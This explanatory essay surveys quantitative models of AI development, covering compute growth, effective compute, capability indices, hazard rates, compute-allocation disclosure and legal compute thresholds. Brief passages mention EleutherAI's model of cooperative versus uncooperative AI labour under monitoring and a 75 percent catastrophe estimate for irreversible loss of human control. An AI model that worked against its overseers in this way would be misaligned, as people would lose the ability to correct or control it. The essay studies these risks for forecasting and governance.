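# How quantitative models of AI development represent compute, capability, security and alignment

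## What these models are and the terms they use

A quantitative scenario model of AI development is a set of equations and input values used to project how AI might progress over months or years. Forecasters, economists and policy researchers build these models to estimate when AI systems will reach particular abilities and how that would affect the economy or public safety.

These models have similar parts. State variables are the quantities a model tracks over time, such as the compute (processing capacity for AI) that a company owns. Equations determine how each state variable changes. Parameters are the constants in those equations, which the modeller sets from data where available and by judgement otherwise. Thresholds are values at which the modeller treats an event as having happened.

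A simple example shows how these terms fit together. Suppose a company uses 10^27 arithmetic operations to train its largest model, and that figure doubles every six months. The size of the training run is the state variable, the doubling is the equation, and six months is the parameter. If the modeller sets a threshold at 10^28 operations, the company crosses it after about 20 months. The path up to that point is a trajectory. If the modeller thinks the doubling time could be anywhere from five to eight months, the crossing could come between months 17 and 27, and the output becomes a distribution of trajectories. Real models have many more variables, which affect each other. For example, better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, so an error in one parameter spreads to the other variables.

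Thresholds serve different purposes in different models. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the same formulas run before and after every milestone, so a milestone such as the Automated Coder (an AI able to take over all of a developer's coding work) only labels a point on a continuous curve. *Dynamical models of AI governability*, from the research group EleutherAI, treats oversight as a contest between cooperative and uncooperative AI labour and has a "high risk" line at an uncooperative share of 10 percent. EleutherAI uses the line to sort trajectories and acknowledges that the exact level is somewhat arbitrary. In the economist Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), by contrast, the threshold changes what a lab does. It is a cap on the monthly risk of catastrophe, and a lab that reaches it slows down and moves the freed compute into safety research.

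Choosing a threshold can be as much a matter of judgement as choosing any parameter. For example, in 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project cut the task length he requires of an Automated Coder from three years of human work to one year, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

### Forecasts, stories and plans

The AI Futures Model is meant to forecast dates accurately, but its developers adjust its results before giving their own forecasts. Eli Lifland, one of the developers, got a median of late 2030 from the model using his own parameters. He moved it to mid 2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data, which the model leaves out. The AI Futures Project states that only some of the parameter values rest on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". The choice of equations is also a judgement, and in this case it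 mattered more than most of the parameter values. When the project replaced its earlier model with this one, the median date for full coding automation moved back by roughly three to five years, and the new modelling changed the team's views more than new evidence had.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier story by some of the same people. Published in April 2025, it follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain through the next few years and has two alternative endings. It gives many figures for training compute, revenue, the security levels of the research organisation RAND (grades of protection against theft), and an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. Five supplements on the AI 2027 research page give the reasoning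 on compute, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security.

*AI 2027* states that it aimed for predictive accuracy, so its scenario is not clearly separate from a forecast. But a story has to pick one date for each event, so it cannot show the full range of a forecast. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* put artificial superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, at April 2028, with a range from June 2027 to beyond 2100. The team later added a note that 2027 had been its most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across cognitive work) and that its medians were somewhat later. The team also warned that the figures up to 2026 came largely from extending straight lines, and that events in 2027 could plausibly run about five times slower or faster than in the story.

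Policy analyses give conditional numbers, which describe what would happen if somebody acted in a certain way. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A* and published in July 2026, is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a commentary by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the share of AI chips that could stay hidden limits the plan. Inspectors find 98.5 percent of existing chips, which leaves 1.5 percent that a cheating government might hide. The project calculates that a secret programme on those chips would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. The two governments therefore have about a decade to get what they want from their agreement, and would have less time if more chips could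 stay hidden.

Gan's paper, also a policy analysis, examines whether a regulator can promise limits on both catastrophe risk and delay. Gan states that the numbers in the worked scenario come from the AI Futures Project's judgements. Across the field, a guess in one model can become an input to another, where it looks better supported than it did in the original.

GATE, an economic model from the research institute Epoch AI, fits none of these uses very well. Its announcement, *GATE* (2025), advises against treating the outputs as precise predictions and presents them as a qualitative picture of how investment, automation and growth affect each other. This advice is sound, because on the default settings 20 percent of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, goes into AI development immediately, which Epoch AI itself calls unrealistic. RAND gives a similar warning about its simulations of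 economic growth from 2025 to 2045, which compare a world of autonomous AI agents with a world of narrower AI tools.

Other scenario sets use no equations. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published on 15 June 2026, scores six uncertainties from 1 to 5: capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Its five scenarios are contrasting combinations of these scores, based on research and expert judgement, and the Office gives no likelihoods for them. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* also has five scenarios. The Centre started with the 512 possible combinations of answers to nine yes-or-no questions and discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. Some of the questions include numerical thresholds, such as whether AI can speed up the whole of AI research at least threefold.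 But without equations connecting the scores or answers, neither set can show how much a change in compute would alter anything else. The qualitative method makes it easier to include factors such as international cooperation and public trust, which have no natural unit and are hard to put in a numerical model without inventing one.

### The mathematical tools

Modellers usually combine several methods. The simplest is trend extrapolation, which extends a past pattern into the future. The AI Futures Project gives the example of revenue at frontier AI companies, which was about $20 billion in late 2025 and growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The project concedes that this extrapolation is somewhat silly, because every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

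Differential equations specify how fast each variable changes, given the current values of all the variables. A production function, a standard tool in economics, converts inputs such as labour, capital and compute into output, and specifies how easily one input can replace another. Hazard models track the chance per unit of time that an event happens. Selection dynamics, which come from evolutionary biology, track the shares of competing populations that reproduce at different rates. In a game, each player chooses with the other players' choices in mind. Several papers that Gan cites treat racing AI developers this way, while Gan's own model replaces the rival with a fixed limit on delay. Monte Carlo simulation runs any of these models under uncertainty. A computer draws the parameters at random, runs the model, repeats this many times and reports the spread of results.

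The present models build on earlier ones. In 1988 Hans Moravec estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs and predicted AGI for 2010, when he expected computers to match it. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report instead estimated the compute needed to train the equivalent of a human brain, and its median forecast was 2050. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model added a feedback loop in which AI automates a growing share of the research tasks that improve AI.

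*GATE* (2025), a technical paper from Epoch AI, builds that idea into a model of the whole economy. One module converts investment into effective compute (training compute adjusted for better software), a second converts effective compute into the share of work tasks that AI can do, and a third converts automation into economic output, part of which is reinvested in AI. A hypothetical "social planner" chooses the investments that maximise the present value of consumption. Real investors, who have partial knowledge and face competitors, may behave differently. Epoch AI offers optional add-ons for uncertainty and for research benefits that spill over to others.

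| Model | Date | Main variables | Formalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's takeoff model | 2023 | Training compute, software efficiency, share of research tasks automated | Economic growth model with feedback from automation |
| Epoch AI, *GATE* | March 2025 | Investment, effective compute, share of tasks automated, output, consumption | Production function, growth model, optimising planner |
| *AI 2027* and its supplements | April 2025 | Training compute, progress multiplier, security level | Narrative, trend extrapolation, estimates for each milestone |
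| AI Futures Project, AI Futures Model | December 2025 | Compute, software efficiency, coding automation, research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) | Trend extrapolation, growth equations, Monte Carlo |
| EleutherAI, governability model | Undated | Cooperative and uncooperative AI labour, coverage of monitoring and repair | Selection dynamics, Monte Carlo |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040: Plan A* | July 2026 | Hidden chips, permitted capability, world output | Narrative with economic and other supplements |
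| Gan, safety knowledge and hazard | 2026 | Compute, capability index, safety knowledge, hazard rate | Differential equations, hazard model |

### Kinds of number

The variables in that table support different kinds of arithmetic, even though all of them are written as numbers. Counts of operations, dollars and months are on ratio scales, which means that zero is none and twice the number is twice the amount.

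Security levels are ordinal, meaning that they rank protection without measuring it. RAND's levels run from SL1 to SL5, according to the class of attacker that each can probably stop. SL4 is stronger than SL2, but not by a defined amount, and the steps between levels need not be equal. To use the levels in an equation, a modeller first has to estimate a number for each one, such as the yearly chance of theft.

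The British scores from 1 to 5 are also ordinal, so averaging a scenario's six scores would produce a meaningless number. The Government Office for Science cautions that the ends of each scale are relative to the present and to the 2030 horizon, so a 1 on capability still describes systems substantially more capable than today's.

The interval scale lies between these two. Its steps are equal, but its zero is arbitrary. Temperature in Celsius is the usual example, since the gap between 10 and 30 degrees is twice the gap between 10 and 20, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. The AI Futures Project relies on this kind of scale when it defines superintelligence as an AI whose gap over the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Checking this would require a scale that measures the distance from the median professional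 to the best one and remains valid for two more such distances beyond the best. No such scale exists for most cognitive work, and the project says that its translation from research ability to general ability is very rough.

Gan's capability index has a similar problem. It runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at an AI that surpasses top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the worked scenario, research at 1 is ten times as fast as at 0 with the same compute, and the formula implies a speed-up of about 3.2 times at the midpoint. The midpoint is defined by this assumed speed-up, so an observer inside a real company could not measure 0.5 directly.

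### FLOP, growth rates and hazard rates

FLOP stands for floating point operations. AI 2027 defines it as the number of individual additions and multiplications that occur while a program runs. This total is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which is a speed. For instance, OpenBrain's new data centres could complete a training run of 10^28 FLOP in 150 days, at a speed of roughly 8 × 10^20 FLOP per second.

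Modellers compare compute totals in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, because the totals are so large. *AI 2027* gives 3 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 and 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, a factor of about 67, or 1.8 orders of magnitude. Working in orders of magnitude makes people less careful about smaller factors. The scenario describes 10^28 FLOP as a thousand times GPT-4's total, although its own figures give 500, and few readers would notice the difference on a logarithmic chart.

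A growth rate can be expressed as a yearly multiple, a monthly percentage or a doubling time, which are interchangeable if growth is steady. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, in line with an estimate by Sevilla and colleagues for training compute since the early 2010s. This is equivalent to growth of about 12 percent a month, fourfold in a year or eightfold in 18 months. Steady growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart, which is why so many forecasts begin with such a line.

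A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard is 0.01 a month, the monthly hazards add up to 0.12 over a year, and the probability that the event has happened by then is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. After two years the total is 0.24 and the probability is about 21 percent. This is slightly less than double because the second year's hazard applies only if the event did not happen in the first year.

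A probability of catastrophe can also be converted back into a hazard. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, as Gan reports it, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent over a full-speed takeoff period of 18 months, the time from the Automated Coder to AI that surpasses top experts. That corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386, or an average of about 0.077 a month. The 75 percent is a judgement. It can't be estimated by counting past cases, as an insurer can do for house fires, because an irreversible loss of human control over AI has never happened.

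## Compute as the measured input

Compute is better grounded in data than most other variables in these models. Outsiders can estimate how much computing a company does from records of its chips, electricity use and spending. Many modellers therefore start with how compute changes over time and derive capability from it.

The size of a training run is a product of several factors:

Training compute = hardware spending × operations per second per dollar × share of the chips given to the run × utilisation × length of the run in seconds

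Utilisation is the fraction of their top speed that the chips reach in practice. Suppose a company spends $6 billion on 200,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second. It uses half of them for a 100-day training run at 30 percent utilisation. The run uses 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 8.64 million seconds, or about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Real runs have reached this scale. xAI built a cluster of over 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train Grok 3. The model came out in February 2025 and was the first that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP in training.

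Because the factors multiply, their growth rates do too. In *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, Shayne Heffernan reports Epoch AI's finding that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Heffernan attributes this to more chips per cluster (1.7 times a year), longer runs (1.5 times) and faster chips (1.4 times). Multiplied together, these rates give growth of only about 3.6 times a year, not five, perhaps because they describe models trained since 2018. Runs also can't keep getting longer indefinitely. At 1.5 times a year, a 100-day run would grow to more than two years after five years.

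### Growth taken as given

The simplest treatment fixes the growth rate in advance. In Gan's paper, compute doubles every six months, and the figures in AI 2027 up to 2026 were largely straight-line extrapolations. Economists call such a path exogenous because nothing that happens inside the model changes it. This is a reasonable simplification for Gan's paper, which is about how a lab uses its compute under a limit on risk, so the source of the compute matters less. But a company in such a model would get four times as much compute every year even if nobody bought its products. Small errors in the rate also compound. Over five years, fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by about 1,000, and fivefold annual growth multiplies it by about 3,100.

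Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) breaks the trend into inputs that readers can dispute separately. It first projects the size of each year's largest training run from hardware spending, performance per dollar and run length. In the median scenario, this size grows 4.6-fold a year, with spending contributing a factor of about 3 and cheaper computing and longer runs together contributing about 1.5. The paper then distributes compute across the year's other models in roughly the pattern that has held since 2010, with a few models near the top and many far below it. Finally, it draws samples from this distribution and counts the models above a given threshold.

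| Scenario | Cost of largest cluster, 2030 | Notable models released in 2030 | Models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | 3 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | 11 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | 56 | 528 |

Even modelling compute takes a good deal of judgement. Epoch AI lowered the spending in the median and aggressive scenarios after calculating that the training runs would together need an unreasonable amount of power in 2030. It also chose paths that roughly match the average forecast of 13 of its staff. The counts cover only "notable" models, such as highly cited or state-of-the-art ones, so they miss many smaller models. Of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP by May 2025, only 156 were notable.

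### Growth slowed by lead times

In an essay with data up to mid-2025, Epoch AI argued that the growth of compute would soon slow. Nobody knows what a thousandfold scale-up would earn, so investors will probably pay for a tenfold step, see what the products earn and then decide on the next. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold step also takes about a year longer than the last. A lab can rent $30 million of chips almost at once. Buying up to $1 billion of them takes about half a year, and a new data centre takes one to two years. At around $300 billion, the industry needs new chip factories, which take four to five years.

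OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but Epoch AI expected lead times to delay it to around 2035. The five-year gap depends heavily on Epoch AI letting the delays accumulate. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is 1.8 orders of magnitude, so a year of delay per tenfold increase would delay the cluster by less than two years if each delay counted only once.

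The parameter is uncertain too. Epoch AI gives it as about a year per order of magnitude in most of the essay and as 8 months near the end, where it also calls 4 months plausible. Its list of lead times fits the higher figure, since four to five years over the four orders of magnitude from $30 million to $300 billion works out to slightly more than a year for each. These are typical times, and a determined company can build faster. xAI finished the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

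Spending since then doesn't show a slowdown. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year, faster than the 2.2-fold in the essay. The contracts behind this growth are also some evidence against the idea that investors wait for results before each step. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of further capacity. Some of the contracts run to 2036, and Anthropic can't end most of them early. The exception among the largest is a deal with SpaceXAI worth up to $120.5 billion, which Anthropic can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

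This suggests that the slowdown will start later than the essay implied. It doesn't refute the lead-time argument, because that argument predicts the longest delays at scales no lab has reached yet.

### Investment chosen inside the model

GATE, Epoch AI's model of the world economy, calculates investment within the model. The social planner divides world output between consumption and AI investment, the three modules turn that investment into extra output, and the planner then divides the larger total.

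If the planner always invested the same share of output, the loop would raise investment slowly. Suppose a $100 trillion economy puts 1 percent into AI, and the resulting automation raises output by 5 percent. The next round of investment is then $1.05 trillion, hardly more than the first. At the start, the planner's choice of share matters far more than growth in output. The planner can calculate in advance what each dollar of investment will return, so it has no reason to start small. GATE's default share therefore starts at 20 percent, before automation has raised output at all.

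Epoch AI's lead-time essay reports that GATE puts the optimal investment at $25 trillion, and calls this prediction dubious. The figure is more than twenty times what the world spends. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts capital spending on AI computing at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The lead-time essay adds that GATE does not model construction delays very explicitly. Realistic delays would reduce the economic effects that GATE predicts.

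The spending trend is better for forecasting compute in 2028. GATE is more useful for questions that can't be answered by extrapolating a trend, such as how far investment would fall if automation proved less valuable than investors expected.

### How companies divide their compute

A company divides its compute among training its next model, running experiments, serving customers and safety research, so its total compute doesn't determine the size of that model. A modeller who knows only the total has to guess how much goes to each use. These uses enter different equations. Experiments affect how fast algorithms improve, and serving customers brings in the money for more chips. In Gan's model, compute for safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe.

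Final training runs can be a small part of a company's compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research. Training runs can therefore grow faster than the company's stock of chips for a while, and the lead-time essay predicted that labs would grow them this way for another year or two. This can't go on much longer, because if the stock grows 2.2-fold a year and training runs grow fivefold, the share used for training must rise about 2.3-fold a year. From 10 percent, it would reach 23 percent after one year and 52 percent after two, and it would pass 100 percent in the third.

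Better figures came out in October 2026, when Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing. Tom's Hardware estimates from the filing that serving customers took at most 27 percent of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, down from as much as 44 percent a year earlier. Training, research and internal use took at least 66 percent. Spending on these grew about fivefold over the year while the total bill grew less than fourfold, so a modeller who kept the 2025 shares fixed would have underestimated Anthropic's research compute.

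The filing doesn't separate training from experiments, or safety from other research. Anthropic had published a figure for safety the month before, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes compute allocation as one of three things for labs to report. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6 percent of Anthropic's AI research compute went to safety in a sample week in July. The share was 12 percent for research done by AI itself. If research takes about two thirds of all compute, the 6 percent is about 4 percent of the total. Anthropic considers its figures conservative, because it counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. The figures also don't measure the whole safety effort. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D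 work* notes that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute.

Outsiders usually have less information about compute use than the companies themselves. Epoch AI notes, in introducing its data on chip users, that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, while Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab share their parent companies' chips, so records of who owns the chips don't show who uses them. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) complain that Anthropic had not filed its contracts to buy computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that many large companies already log compute by project, although they have no common accounting standard.

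### A proposal for verified disclosure

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed that frontier AI companies regularly report how they use their compute and let outside auditors check the reports. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) presents this as a first step towards "pacing", or deliberately delaying AI of a given capability. In August the project had already suggested using compute shares for pacing. According to its *How to pace the US frontier*, one way to enforce a temporary pause would be to make companies use all their compute for inference, which means running finished models.

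Lifland argues that almost any limit on AI development fails if a company can break it on chips that nobody is watching. If a government requires approval for large training runs, inspectors have to know that no unapproved run is taking place in any data centre. A rule that delays the internal use of new models has the same problem, since inspectors must be able to tell internal work from customers' work. Inspectors would have to confirm that the compute they can see is doing what the company claims, and that the company has no other compute.

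Lifland wants to limit research as well as training runs. If researchers keep improving algorithms while large runs are paused, the unused improvements accumulate. Capability could then jump when the runs resume, or a rival could steal the improvements in the meantime. Lifland has medium confidence in these arguments.

A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026) described in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* how a disclosure might work. The company logs every workload, including the chips and hours it used and who ran it. It converts different chips into a common unit and sorts the work into categories such as serving customers, capabilities research, other research and idle time. About every two weeks, it publishes each category's share of compute with an estimated error rate, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as not advancing capabilities. An auditor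 verifies the result. Dean and Larsen concede that this basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent.

Classification will probably be harder than logging. Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, and they admit that they can't define this precisely. Their rule is stricter than Anthropic's, so Anthropic's 6 percent for safety might well be lower under it. Still, a regular series of figures classified under one consistent rule would let modellers replace a guessed parameter with an observed one.

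### What outsiders can measure now

Evidence about compute is strongest for the world total and gets weaker at smaller scales, down to a single model. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported Epoch AI's total for chips sold, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. By May, Epoch AI put the total at around 20 million. Epoch AI estimates these totals from financial reports and analysts' figures because chip makers often don't publish exact sales. Bug's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*, a Croatian news report, adds that the data start in 2022 for Nvidia and Google but only in 2024 for the other makers.

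An outsider who knows a data centre's power supply can estimate an approximate ceiling on its compute. Epoch AI estimated that the 15 million H100 equivalents needed over 10 gigawatts, so a one-gigawatt data centre could hold roughly 1.5 million of them. The power supply doesn't show whether the chips are training a model or answering customers.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of the compute that five AI developers use, whether they own it or rent it. Epoch AI called its earlier estimates of this kind more tentative than its usual data. To estimate the compute used for one closed 2026 model from its developer's total, an outsider would also need to know what share went into that model, which developers seldom publish. Data was already missing for many earlier models. Epoch AI had training compute figures for only 44 of 70 notable new models in 2023.

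People also use "compute growth" to mean several different quantities, and a modeller who applies the growth rate of one to another will project the wrong path.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models since 2020 | 5 times | Heffernan, relaying Epoch AI |
| Largest training run, median projection to 2030 | 4.6 times | Epoch AI |
| Compute in Gan's model | 4 times | Assumption |
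| Anthropic's compute spending | 4 times | Josh You |
| Total capacity of AI chips since 2022 | 3.3 times | Bug |
| OpenAI's compute spending, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 2.2 times | Epoch AI |

### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators have used training compute to decide which models need closer oversight. The European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4, trained with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, is above that threshold.

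American rules have mostly used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) cites a California bill, SB 1047, and a 2025 federal rule on exporting the weights of models above that threshold. California's governor vetoed the bill in 2024, and the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the export rule. Another California law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and uses 10^26 FLOP to define a frontier model.

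Compute suits use as the measured input because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. An outsider can check the calculation from the number of chips, their speed and the running time. Regulators also have few places to inspect, because only a few companies have enough computing power for frontier work (United Nations, 2025).

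Training compute is much weaker as a measure of danger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), from the Institute for Law & AI, recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, partly because better algorithms reduce the compute that an advanced model needs. If software efficiency doubled every year, a developer could match today's 10^26 FLOP model in two years with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the American threshold.

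After the main pretraining stage, developers now train models to reason, and Epoch AI warns that this can raise capability a lot for relatively little compute. A future model might therefore stay well under a compute threshold and still exceed the abilities that legislators had in mind. Developers can also let a finished model run for longer on each question. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* concludes that thresholds may become less useful as more of a system's performance comes from this extra computation.

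A fixed compute threshold also covers more models over time. Epoch AI's median projection is that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030. Regulators would have to examine all of them or raise the threshold, and raising it would exempt models whose abilities once seemed to justify scrutiny.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants labs to agree on limits based partly on a different measure, log-perplexity, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen. On OpenAI's own code, the score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model. Better algorithms lower the score even when compute stays the same, so this kind of limit would remain effective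 as software improves. But labs split text into pieces in different ways and train on different data, so their scores are hard to compare, and the measure may miss abilities that a model gains from reasoning training.

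## From compute to a capability scale

Because better algorithms and training data get more out of each operation, modellers convert training compute into effective compute:

E = C × S

C is training compute in FLOP. S is software efficiency, which equals 1 in a base year and rises as software improves. If training a model in 2026 takes a quarter of the compute that training an equally capable model took in 2024, S has risen from 1 to 4. A training run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 then has an effective compute of 4 × 10^26.

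Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report made this conversion, and Davidson's takeoff model, GATE and the AI Futures Model also use it. A company can calculate C from its chips and running times, but a modeller has to infer S from how capable models turn out to be, which requires a scale of capability.

### Combining benchmarks into one score

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for testing AI models. Most recent benchmarks stay informative for only a year or two, until the best models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, gets round this by joining many benchmarks into one long scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which starts from one equation:

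Score = σ(slope × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, a model with a capability of 2.5 would score 82 percent, and one at 3 would score 95 percent. Models at 4 and 5 would both score over 99 percent, so only a harder benchmark could separate them.

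Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and calculated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit them best. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests. The equation only determines differences, since adding 1 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a benchmark that current models find easy. On this scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

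The published ECI uses more convenient numbers. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI capabilities, the scale is fixed at 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. It is an interval scale, like Celsius, so a score of 150 doesn't mean 15 percent more capability than a score of 130.

A single score hides differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than expected from their overall capability, and worse on one that uses images. The score also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without changing the questions.

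Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The rate seemed to nearly double from April 2024, but their method also detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that contained none.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and found that the company's own index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that it may exaggerate the real improvement.

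### Estimating software efficiency

A capability scale lets a modeller separate the effect of better software from the effect of more compute. Ho and colleagues first looked at families of models that Meta had trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. On average, ten times as much compute added 0.39 units of capability. They then subtracted the effect of compute from the capability of the best models over time. The remainder, which they attributed to software, rose by about 0.30 units a year. They calculated that achieving the same gain through compute alone would have taken about six times as much compute, so S grows about sixfold a year.

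The result depends heavily on the first step, because a small change in the value of compute produces a large change in the final factor, as the estimates for the three families show. The last column adds the effect of compute growing fivefold a year.

| Model family | Capability from 10 times the compute | Yearly gain from software | Yearly growth of S | Total yearly gain with fivefold compute growth |
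|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.41 | 0.30 | 5 times | 0.59 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 4 times | 0.58 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 20 times | 0.59 |

With statistical uncertainty included, the estimates range from a factor of 1 (no improvement) to a factor of 50 per year. Ho and colleagues were more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to leave it out. Their method assumes that better software helps small and large training runs equally, but they had too little data to test this.

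Estimates also differ because researchers measure different things. Work by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues in 2024 estimated that S grows about threefold a year. In the 2025 paper, the central estimate rises from 6 to 9 when calculated from the most efficient models at each date instead of the most capable ones. An analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimated catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to match an earlier model's capability, at 16 to 60 times a year. Catching up may take less compute because followers can copy known methods. They can also train a small model on a large model's output, a technique called distillation, and the large model's compute then doesn't appear in the small model's total. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models to avoid this problem.

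To get the annual growth factor of effective compute, multiply the growth factors of compute and S, or add them in orders of magnitude. Compute that grows fivefold a year adds 0.70 orders of magnitude. Threefold growth in S adds another 0.48, for a total of 1.18 a year, while sixfold growth adds 0.78, for a total of 1.48. After five years, the two forecasts of effective compute differ by a factor of 32.

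This makes the disagreement look worse than it is for a simple extrapolation. In the table, S grows by a factor of 4 to 20 a year, but the total yearly gain in capability is almost the same in every row. The past growth of capability is known, so an estimate that attributes more of it to software must attribute less to compute. If a modeller took the growth of S from one study and the value of effective compute from another, the two estimates would no longer offset each other.

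The disagreement matters much more if compute stops growing, whether because of construction delays or a pause agreed by governments. If software kept improving at its past rate, capability would still rise by 0.26 units a year on the LLaMA 2 estimate, a little under half the previous pace, and by 0.40 on the LLaMA 3.1 estimate, about two thirds of the previous pace. Software progress might also slow, since researchers need compute for their experiments.

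### From brains to benchmarks

To forecast a milestone from effective compute, a modeller has to know how much the milestone requires. For decades, forecasters based this number on the human brain. In 1999 Moravec moved his date for AGI from 2010 to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg also compared computers' processing speed with the brain's, and predicted AGI in the late 2020s.

Cotra's report, known as "biological anchors", used the compute needed to train a brain as its scale. A forecaster could express the effective compute of the largest training run as a fraction of that amount and project when the fraction would reach 100 percent.

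Davidson's model and GATE set the requirement for AGI in the same way but add a second point to the scale. Both include an estimate of how much more effective compute AI needs to do all research tasks than to do 20 percent of them. Davidson's settings originally gave AGI in 2040. Compute and software have since grown faster than he expected, and the AI Futures Project reports that the updated model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034.

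The AI Futures Project thinks brain-based forecasts have a surprisingly good record. But nobody can check their compute requirement until the milestone arrives, while benchmarks provide new evidence with every model. The AI Futures Model therefore sets its requirement by extending the trend in METR's time horizon benchmark.

### METR's time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An AI's time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the AI has a given chance of completing. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark the answers.

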